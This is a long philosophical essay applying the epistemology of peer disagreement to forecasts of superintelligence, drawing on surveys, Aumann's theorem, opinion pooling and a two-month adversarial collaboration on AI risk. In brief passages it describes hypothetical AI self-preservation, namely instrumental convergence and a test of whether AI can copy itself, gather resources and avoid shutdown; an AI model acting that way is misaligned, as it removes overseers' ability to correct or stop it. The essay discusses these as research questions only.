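Christensen argues that disagreement can be a reason to lower confidence even when both opinions are reasonable. In his example, two doctors have studied the same patient. One gives 65 per cent to the simpler diagnosis, and the other gives 65 per cent to the diagnosis that fits the data slightly better. The simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. If the first doctor admits that the colleague's estimate has equal support, he can hardly justify putting the patient through it. Similarly, proponents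 often give more weight to recent trends, while sceptics give more weight to how rarely such dramatic predictions come true. Anyone who attributes this difference to temperament still has to explain why their own weighting is more likely to produce the right date.

### What the original evidence still counts for

On the steadfast view, a person can sometimes reasonably keep an opinion that a peer rejects. Thomas Kelly defended a strong version in 2005, arguing that the two peers' opinions cancel out and leave only the original evidence, so whoever judged it correctly need not change their opinion. He later took a middle position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, where he argued that both the original evidence and the peers' opinions count.

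He objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have reacted to it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 per cent. One peer says 20, and the other misjudges the evidence and says 80. On the equal-weight view both must move to 50, although only one of them made a mistake. If the evidence instead supports 30 per cent, but one peer says 70 and the other 90, the view implies that they should settle on 80 and have good reason to be that confident. Two employees of an AI company who had misread the same chart could reassure each other in this way. Defenders of equal weight reply that each peer responded sensibly to learning what a competent person thought, even though their original error remains.

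Kelly also considers a friend who says that each diner's share is $450, more than the whole bill. Nobody should take that answer as seriously as an answer of $43, because the evidence against it is overwhelming. But he accepts that people should give weight to others' opinions even when they are right themselves. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if every colleague independently rejects it, since the mathematician can't be certain who made the mistake. How much someone should change their view depends on how strong the evidence is and how many people have judged it independently.

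Claims about AI vary greatly in how direct their evidence is. Anyone can rerun the computer check on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an eminent doubter's opinion of it hardly matters. The evidence about when superintelligence will arrive is much more indirect, and people extrapolate from it to dates decades apart, so by Kelly's standard other people's opinions should count for a lot. He also agrees that a third party who knows only that two equally informed people say 20 and 80 per cent can reasonably say 50. Many onlookers are in roughly that position, so they can give both sides equal weight without resolving the philosophers' dispute.

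Another objection is that the equal-weight view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not every expert on disagreement accepts the view, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. Christensen replies that much more obvious rules can undermine themselves in the same way. For example, someone who has thought about a claim for ten minutes should drop it on learning that a thousand better-informed people have independently rejected it. If a thousand such people rejected that rule, anyone following it would have to abandon it, but this possibility does not make it a bad rule.

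### Whether anyone can identify a peer

The friends at the restaurant know they are peers because they have compared their sums many times, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting when superintelligence will arrive. The people who argue about it also disagree about related questions, such as whether chip shortages will slow research, what benchmarks measure, and how quickly firms will adopt new machines.

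Elga thinks the equal-weight view does not force people to give up every controversial opinion, because controversial questions are often connected to many others. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. Ann therefore does not consider Beth as likely as herself to be right about abortion. If she set aside all the connected questions, she would have little basis for judging Beth's moral reasoning.

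Applied to AI, Elga's rule would let Kokotajlo discount Erdil's forecast because he thinks Erdil is wrong about how far AI can improve without more chips, and Erdil could discount Kokotajlo's for the same reason. Both might be following the rule correctly, but an onlooker would learn nothing about which of them to believe. In practice, the rule also leads people to defer mostly to those who already agree with them.

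In some disagreements, the parties also dispute what counts as evidence. This is partly true here, since proponents and sceptics may expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. But the two sides share some standards. Sceptics would change their minds if machines were doing nearly all the work of a large company, and proponents would change theirs if progress stopped for ten years.

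Exact peers are rare, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a comparison that makes this less important. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but an observer who cannot tell which is heavier has no reason to bet on either. Similarly, people who cannot tell whether they are better placed than an opponent should respond much as they would to a peer. To stand firm, they need a reason to trust themselves more, other than the fact that the opponent disagrees.

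The available forecasting records do not favor either camp. Superforecasters and AI experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, and respondents who expected HLMI early predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it late. These results make it harder for someone in either group to dismiss the other, but they cover only short-run questions and do not show that the groups are equally good at predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

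### Aumann's theorem

A mathematical result seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability after taking account of the evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

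The result is less mysterious in an example. Two people start with even odds that a machine will pass a certain test. One has private evidence that is four times as likely if it will pass as if it will fail, and so says 80 per cent. The other has private evidence that is twice as likely if it will fail, and says 33 per cent. If each knows how the other reasons, they can work back from these numbers to the strength of the evidence. Provided the two pieces of evidence are independent, both arrive at

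odds = 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or a probability of 67 per cent.

They agree without describing their evidence to each other. Their answer differs from the midpoint, about 57 per cent, because one person's evidence was stronger.

The proof needs more than the theorem mentions. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), it must also be common knowledge between the two that they share a particular prior and that each revises it by the rules of probability. Several of the conditions fail in the dispute over AI:

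- **The same event.** Two people who give different probabilities for "AGI by 2030" may have different machines in mind.
- **Common knowledge of each other's opinions.** Respondents to a survey do not know one another's answers. Kokotajlo and Erdil came closer, since they exchanged probabilities of an intelligence explosion face to face, but one remained above 50 per cent and the other at 10 to 20.
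- **Shared priors.** Williams's responsible sceptic starts from the premise that crazy things rarely happen. Many proponents start from the assumption that a steady trend will continue.
- **Perfect reasoning.** Nobody revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires, and nobody supposes that an opponent does.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that blaming a dispute entirely on different priors is not a satisfactory excuse. *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) concludes that rational people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. To prefer your own prior to someone else's, you need some reason to think that whatever produced yours was better at tracking the truth. Such a reason would be hard to find for a researcher whose sense of what is plausible came mainly from enthusiastic colleagues at an AI company, or from a university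 department where talk of superintelligence invited ridicule.

The theorem therefore does not show that either Kokotajlo or Erdil is being unreasonable, only that something must explain why two people still disagree after hearing each other out. Hanson and Tyler Cowen go further in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, arguing that typical disagreements are dishonest.

### Two ways of pooling opinions

Someone who decides to give two opinions equal weight still has to choose a formula. Suppose a proponent gives superintelligence a 90 per cent chance by 2040 and a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. The plain average is

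(90 + 1) / 2 = 45.5 per cent.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them and taking the square root. The proponent's odds are 9 to 1, and the sceptic's are 1 to 99:

√(9 × 1/99) ≈ 0.30, and 0.30 / 1.30 ≈ 23 per cent.

Both formulas give the two people equal weight, but one answer is about twice the other because the formulas handle extreme confidence differently. If the sceptic went from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the plain average would fall only from 45.5 per cent to about 45, while the other method's answer would fall from 23 per cent to 9.

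The plain average makes sense if an onlooker thinks that one of the two has the right probability but cannot tell which. Its weakness is that the result depends on whether the onlooker averages before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose both people see something four times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2040 as if it is not. The proponent moves to about 97 per cent and the sceptic to 4, so their new average is 51 per cent. An onlooker who had already adopted the average of 45.5 per cent, and then took account of the same evidence, would reach 77 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 55 per cent in either order.

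That method also has a serious weakness, because a single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero. About a quarter of the AAAI fellows whom Etzioni polled in 2016 said that superintelligence would never arrive. If even one of them meant this literally, the pooled chance would be zero.

The method used to combine experts' probabilities makes little difference when their opinions are moderate. If one expert puts the probability of an intelligence explosion at 20 per cent and another at 50, the plain average is 35 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 33. But many people in this debate hold more extreme opinions, so a pooled forecast, such as Grace and colleagues' date of 2047, depends partly on the formula used.

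Moving halfway towards each person in turn is unreliable because the result depends on the order. An onlooker who starts at 50 per cent ends up at 35.5 per cent after meeting the proponent and then the sceptic, but at about 58 per cent after meeting them in the opposite order. To treat everyone equally, the onlooker has to average all three opinions at once, which gives 47 per cent.

### Opinions from shared sources

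Combining many opinions improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel out, but this does not work for errors they share. Suppose that *n* people are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of their opinions is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

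effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation *r* of 0.5, the opinions of 100 people count as 100 / 50.5, or about two, independent opinions. Asking more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is two here. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 opinions count as about nine, and the 2,778 replies to the 2023 AI Impacts survey would count as about ten.

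Nobody has measured how correlated forecasters' errors about superintelligence are, and the correlation may differ between pairs of people. It is very unlikely to be zero, since forecasters look at the same METR charts, read the same essays and often know one another. A survey's large sample size therefore adds little evidence that its respondents are right.

Kelly gives an example from his own subject, philosophy. G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had trained at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning and those that are true because of facts about the world. Those who had trained at Harvard mostly rejected it, as Harvard's leading philosopher did. Cohen could not believe that so many students had reached their teachers' conclusions independently. The division between company and university researchers over self-improving AI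 may partly have a similar cause.

When students adopt their teacher's view, their agreement adds little to the teacher's own opinion. The shared opinion may still be right, and a student who adopts a good teacher's view may be more reliable than one who works alone. But if the errors of 100 researchers at one company have a correlation of 0.5, three equally accurate outsiders whose errors are independent carry more weight than all 100 together.

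Kelly also concludes that people who assume that opinions are independent will be too quick to follow a majority, or to suspend judgement when the experts are divided, and will pay too little attention to the arguments. Discounting repeated opinions makes the original evidence relatively more important.

### The dispute over modesty

*Common Sense as a Prior*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, takes a modest view of how far people should trust their own reasoning when respectable opinion is against it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, quotes its main principle in *Is my view contrarian?*: people should start from what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe" if those people wanted accurate views and had the same evidence. The signs of trustworthiness should be ones that many people would accept, such as academic or business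 success, so that nobody can simply pick people who already agree with them.

Muehlhauser found this hard to apply to AI. He was testing his view that AGI would probably turn out extremely badly, but the same difficulty applies to views about when AGI will arrive. Neither AI researchers nor specialists in AI's long-term effects were clearly the right group to ask, and the specialists might have chosen the subject because they already thought AGI was near. He compares this with religion. Most specialists in the arguments about God's existence are believers, and nearly all of them believed before they knew the arguments, while most philosophers and physicists are atheists. Whether atheism is contrarian therefore depends on which experts you ask. When Muehlhauser cannot find an obvious and trustworthy group, he stops trying to decide whether his view is contrarian and remains very uncertain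 about it.

Beckstead's principle also requires some guesswork, because few judges, executives or biologists have studied METR's assessment of Anthropic or Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion. A proponent can easily imagine the assessment alarming them, and a sceptic can just as easily imagine it leaving them unimpressed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligence for more than two decades, rejects this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that institutions can keep making a mistake when nobody inside them would gain by correcting it, and that a careful outsider can sometimes recognise this. His examples include the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was plainly too tight.

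The history of AI gives some support to each side. Someone who deferred to the superforecasters in 2022 would have thought an Olympiad gold medal for AI by 2025 very unlikely, and would have done better to trust a good argument for faster progress. But the researchers who promised human-level AI within a few decades of 1955 also trusted their own arguments and were wrong. Respectable opinion can be badly mistaken even when no particular dissenter had good reason to reject it.

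After rereading Yudkowsky's book, Hanson took a position between the two in *On Disagreement, Again*. He thinks that people with no more expertise than others can justify rejecting an apparent consensus only if they can identify a particularly strong way the subject disrupts most people's thinking. For example, when his wife wakes him to say that he is snoring and he denies it, she can reasonably trust herself because she is awake and he is only half awake. A few weak signs of bias in one's opponents are not enough, since the opponents could probably find as many in return. Hanson suggests that people who think they are more rational than their opponents should ask whether they reliably defer to those who seem smarter and better informed than they are, because if they don't, they are probably just being stubborn.

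Hanson allows more freedom to disagree to specialists who know nearly as much about a subject as anyone but lack the credentials to prove it, provided that their insight could not quickly have brought anyone money or status. Other people might then have had the same insight without the world noticing. This described the few people who studied superintelligence in the 1990s. It fits less well now that investors and companies stand to make fortunes by correctly predicting AI progress.

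Most people who disagree about the date would therefore need to show that the subject has seriously distorted their opponents' thinking. Researchers face social pressures, but these push company and university staff in opposite directions, and none is comparable to being half asleep. Hanson thinks ordinary social pressure biases a consensus only modestly. A bias that small might justify a date some years earlier or later than most experts give, but not near-certainty that superintelligence will arrive by 2028, or that it never will.

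## The charge that opponents are uninformed

People can avoid treating an opponent as a peer by deciding that the opponent has not studied the question. Proponents often say that clever people dismiss superintelligence because they have seen only a caricature of the case for it, and that most would change their minds if they worked through the real arguments.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested something similar in July 2023 to explain why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had stayed much less worried about AI than the experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, quote his remark that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little even for a smart person. Alexander was writing about danger, but the same explanation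 could apply to doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive.

Sceptics say that proponents are the uninformed ones. In their view, proponents have read one another's essays closely but know too little cognitive science to see how much of human thought a benchmark misses, and too little economics and history to know how slowly firms adopt new technology. One forecaster complained that the experts who worried about AI spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, partly confirmed this. He said he had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype, and he was not ready to explain to them why he disagreed.

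Both charges are true of some people, but the important question is how much of the disagreement ignorance explains. Few of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But Thorstad has examined the main arguments for an intelligence explosion in detail and doubts that one will happen. Erdil doubts that one is near, although he co-wrote a paper that proponents cite. Among proponents, the charge of knowing nothing about cognitive science does not fit Hinton.

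### Field's survey

The best evidence for the proponents' charge comes from Severin Field, who later co-wrote the interview study of company and university researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was working.

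Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things like resources and its own survival. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Another was "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

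In general, the people least familiar with the safety terms were the least concerned about catastrophe. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. Field also calls the relationship strong, but it is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

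People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the phrase means.

Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the arguments makes people concerned. The concern may come before the study, as belief may have for Muehlhauser's religious specialists. A student who already worries about AI, for example, may apply for a safety fellowship and learn the vocabulary there. Someone else may pick up both the vocabulary and the concern from friends. Safety researchers know these terms because of their job, and a handful of them could produce much of a correlation this weak.

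Field's data would support the sceptics' charge just as well. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, especially about difficult topics. If the survey suggests that ignorance of safety research causes complacency, it may also suggest that ignorance of machine learning causes alarm. Some respondents clearly thought that it does. One objected to a passage that predicted progress by extending a graph, and wrote that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that".

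Most of the survey measured beliefs about danger, but two of its statements are relevant to whether and when advanced AI will arrive. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superintelligence in those fields. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
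| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The first statement combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry. The second is closer to a question about the technology alone, and the safety researchers were much more optimistic about it than the people who build or study AI systems for a living. But every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 and 3.57 is 25/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered. Such a small group, mostly from one fellowship, is weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

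The survey also included a small experiment, in which respondents rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four passages. Field assigned the passages at random, so earlier beliefs could not determine who read what, which makes the experiment a better test of whether information changes minds. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell on AI, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mainly about other technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. However, respondents read for only five minutes, and proponents could fairly reply that nobody absorbs a complicated argument so quickly.

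### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much stronger treatment in April and May 2023. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under rules meant to stop them from caricaturing each other, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the study, recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The study was about danger, but participants also made forecasts about the arrival of powerful AI.

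Eleven participants were concerned about the danger. They were safety researchers and other specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, doubted the danger. All eleven doubters had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament.

The doubters first read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in the subject. The two groups debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median doubter spent 80 hours on the project,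 compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The doubters' median estimate rose only from 0.10 per cent to 0.12, though it should have risen a good deal if they had simply not heard the arguments before. The concerned group's median fell from 25 per cent to 20, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI, which had nothing to do with the doubters' arguments.

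Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that the doubters thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make AI reliably pursue human aims. But in summarizing the concerned group's case, the doubters gave much more prominence than that group did to the idea that even an unlikely disaster justifies great caution.

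Rosenberg and colleagues call the study moderate evidence against the charge of ignorance in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" is fairer, because they chose doubters who had already met some of the arguments in 2022 and remained unpersuaded. The result is therefore weak evidence about people hearing the arguments for the first time. The study was a poorer test of the sceptics' charge against the concerned group, because that group spent less than half as long on the project and the organisers gave it no comparable reading list on economics or the history of technology. One concerned participant said afterwards that the doubters' most helpful point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy, which suggests that the sceptics' charge is partly true.

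Small changes of opinion are also common when scholars work with their opponents on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Participants seldom gave up their original theories.

### What the two groups expected

The participants' other forecasts show that the doubters were not, for the most part, sceptical that powerful AI would arrive. The figures are medians:

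| Question | Concerned group | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World output in some year by 2070 is over 15% above its previous peak | 43% | 2% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
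| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030 | 33% | 19% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. That falls somewhat short of superintelligence, because the remaining domains could include important ones. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century, and they gave it almost the same probability, with the doubters' estimate slightly higher. Someone who had seen only the estimates of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent might have guessed that only one group expected powerful AI.

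The two groups disagreed sharply about what would follow. The 405-year gap concerns when AI will have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, and three of the eleven doubters answered "never". The doubters argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that AI's physical skills would lag behind its intellectual ones, and that firms or governments might not deploy powerful AI widely. The median doubter gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with the concerned group's 4 per cent. On rapid economic growth, the doubters' highest estimate (11.2 per cent) was below the concerned group's lowest (15 per cent). The main disagreement about AI itself was therefore over how quickly it would go from matching most human abilities to surpassing all of them, and how quickly it would transform the world.

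Two of the forecasts can already be compared with events. The question about mathematics covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's famous list of 1900, and one other. It required only that prompts to an AI system produce the key pieces of a solution, without the Clay Institute's two-year wait. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge's proof with Claude appears to meet the condition. The Brier scores are

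doubters: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

concerned group: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

The doubters, who supposedly did not understand AI, made the better forecast, as their lower score shows, although both groups thought the event unlikely. The concerned group did better on the other question, since AI systems now roughly match superforecasters. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, so neither result shows much about who knew more. But together the results don't support the idea that only one group was informed about AI's abilities.

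### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Most of the cruxes they considered would have answers by 2030. They made forecasts on several dozen of about 250 ideas, estimating how likely each event was and how dangerous they would think AI was if it happened.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median doubter gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming somewhat less worried if METR found no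 such abilities.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who gives an event a 0.1 per cent chance cannot consistently expect to find strong evidence for it. If *p* is the chance of seeing evidence that would raise the estimate to 1 per cent, then

*p* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *p* ≤ 10%.

A confident doubter should therefore expect most future evidence to change their estimate little, and so should someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that superintelligence is coming. An opponent may mistake this for closed-mindedness, but that depends on how far the person would move if something unexpected happened. If METR had found those abilities, the median doubter would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

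Much of the disagreement seemed to come from general views about how the world works. The doubters started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group trusted such reasoning more, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Reading more about AI would not necessarily change either starting point.

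### Naive realism

People readily accuse their opponents of ignorance, whether or not the charge is true. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described a tendency they called naive realism. According to Colby College, people who show it believe that they see the world objectively and that others will interpret information as they do. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross explained that people usually start by assuming that opponents would agree if someone told them how things really are. When the opponents hear the facts and still disagree, people conclude that the opponents must be biased.

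Naive realism also leads people to misjudge what their opponents believe. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) asked partisans what they thought about the abortion debate and a racially charged incident in New York, and what they guessed others thought. The partisans did see these matters differently, but overestimating the differences was far more common. A proponent who assumes that anyone unworried about AI must think powerful AI impossible may be making the same kind of mistake.

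Some people who dismiss superintelligence have indeed read nothing about it, and some who predict it have never considered how firms adopt technology. But if people tend to call their opponents ignorant whether or not they are, an onlooker learns little from the accusation. People can also accuse an opponent of naive realism as easily as they can accuse them of not reading enough.

### When "informed" comes to mean "agrees"

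The charge is reasonable as long as something could refute it. It stops being so when the standard rises each time an opponent meets it:

1. A proponent says that a sceptic has not read the arguments.
2. The sceptic has read them, so the proponent says that the sceptic has not understood them.
3. The sceptic summarises them correctly, so the proponent says that the sceptic has not truly absorbed them.
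4. By now the only way for the sceptic to prove understanding is to agree.

If doubting that superintelligence is coming counts as proof of being uninformed, then "no informed person doubts that superintelligence is coming" is true by definition and is no evidence about superintelligence. Sceptics can do the same by insisting that anyone who really understood economics would expect slow change, and then dismissing every economist who expects fast change as not really understanding economics.

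Alexander's suggestion was better than this because it could be proved wrong. It implied that more time with the arguments would bring the groups closer, and 80 hours barely moved the doubters. Someone could still say that the doubters needed 800 hours, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument. A student can recite a proof without seeing why it works, for example, but a teacher can check for deeper understanding by asking the student to find a planted error or prove something similar. People who say that their opponents lack this understanding should be able to name a comparable check that does not require agreeing with them.

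The adversarial collaboration also showed how each side can recognise only its own experts as informed. Participants considered what they would think if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger by 2030. The median concerned participant would then have put the danger at 6 per cent, but the median doubter would not have changed their estimate. The doubters would have responded most to superforecasters changing their minds. Each group probably reasoned that people it trusted would change their minds only for good reasons. This is sensible if the trust rests on a record of good judgement, but if it rests on agreement, no number of opposing experts could count against the group's view.

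### Restating the other side's case

A fairer test of whether people are informed is to ask them to state the opposing case well enough that its supporters accept it as their own. This separates understanding from agreement, and both sides can take the test.

Many common dismissals would fail the test of describing an opponent's argument in terms the opponent would accept. Proponents argue from measured trends and AI's growing share of AI research. Their argument does not depend on consciousness, so it is inaccurate to say they believe a big enough chatbot will wake up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity but to spread slowly, which a proponent misses by saying that sceptics think AI is just autocomplete. The test has to be applied to a particular person's argument, because Thorstad would not accept a summary of LeCun's views as his own.

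The people who hold a view also have to judge whether their opponents understand it. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers decided for themselves that the two sets of summaries matched. They did not directly ask participants during the project whether the other group had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it had not. A stricter test would mix genuine statements of a position with opponents' imitations, remove the names, and ask people who hold the position to pick out the genuine ones. The opponents would pass if those people did no better than chance.

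A person can pass this test, and so know the argument, but still weigh it incorrectly. An engineer who fails it because he cannot explain Good's argument may still be right that a particular chip shortage will last five years. But a person who rejects a conclusion without being able to say why others accept it has not yet given a good reason to dismiss their view. An onlooker can give that person's confidence less weight without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

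## The charge that opponents are insincere

An opponent who can state the arguments correctly and still rejects them is not uninformed, so people often suspect insincerity instead. Critics accuse proponents of exaggerating the prospect of superintelligence to attract money or get the laws they want, and sceptics of downplaying it to protect their standing, funding or peace of mind. Nobody can observe motives directly, but people's interests and actions are often visible, and onlookers can work out roughly how much these should count.

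### The charge against proponents

O’Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the heads of AI companies of "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that such predictions serve them in several ways:

- A company that is building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook its lack of steady profits.
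- If the invention is also dangerous, the company can present itself as the one responsible guardian.
- Talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as software that controls every movement of a warehouse worker.
- A date five to twenty years away is near enough to justify investment now, but too distant for anyone to be held to it.

The last point fits some of the history, because researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the 1950s. But they began long before any company's value depended on the promise, so investment cannot be the whole explanation. The point also fits the most confident proponents badly. Kokotajlo, for example, expects superintelligence in 2027, a prediction that can soon be checked.

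Another accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its industry so that they hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council on science and technology, has repeatedly accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of this. On 30 November Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A $10 million audit, for example, would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year, but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August.

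People who disagree about regulation share this suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* opposes stricter rules and doubts the motives of someone so "economically vested in the AI race". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Amodei answered the charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anyone can check this by reading the proposals, without guessing what Amodei privately wants.

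Even if Sacks is right about the rules, that would not show that superintelligence is unlikely or far away. Kahn quotes him calling advanced AI "too powerful to centralize", so Sacks does not dismiss it as hype. He and Amodei disagree mainly about who should control it.

### The charge against sceptics

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. The scepticism he discussed included doubts that anyone could build superintelligence and doubts that it would be dangerous. He drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s resisted regulation by encouraging the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Other industries later encouraged similar doubts about acid rain and global warming. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question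 better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim. One person can have both aims at once.

Baum found no campaign on the scale of the tobacco industry's, and he took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He did see hints of other motives in three groups:

- **AI researchers.** Broken promises had cost the field dearly before. After a critical report in 1973, for example, the British Science Research Council slashed its support for AI. Researchers who play down superintelligence may be trying to prevent another round of inflated hopes and lost grants.
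- **Public intellectuals.** Baum thought that Steven Pinker's doubts served a broader story about human progress, but acknowledged that he had no evidence of Pinker's motives.
- **Company leaders.** Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had both expressed doubts, and both companies had reasons to avoid regulation.

The comparison with tobacco no longer fits the leading AI companies well. Cigarette makers profited from doubt about their product's effects, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic profit when investors believe that their products will soon do almost anything. Their leaders also now ask for regulation. A financial motive for doubt is easier to find elsewhere. LeCun's new company, for example, stands to gain if language models reach a dead end.

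Baum's suggestion about researchers has held up better. Some people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that academics risked ridicule by discussing self-improving AI. Opponents could also be motivated by comfort. For example, a translator with thirty years' experience may prefer to think that no machine will ever do the job as well. But the same applies to a proponent who hopes that superintelligence will cure a relative's disease.

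### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

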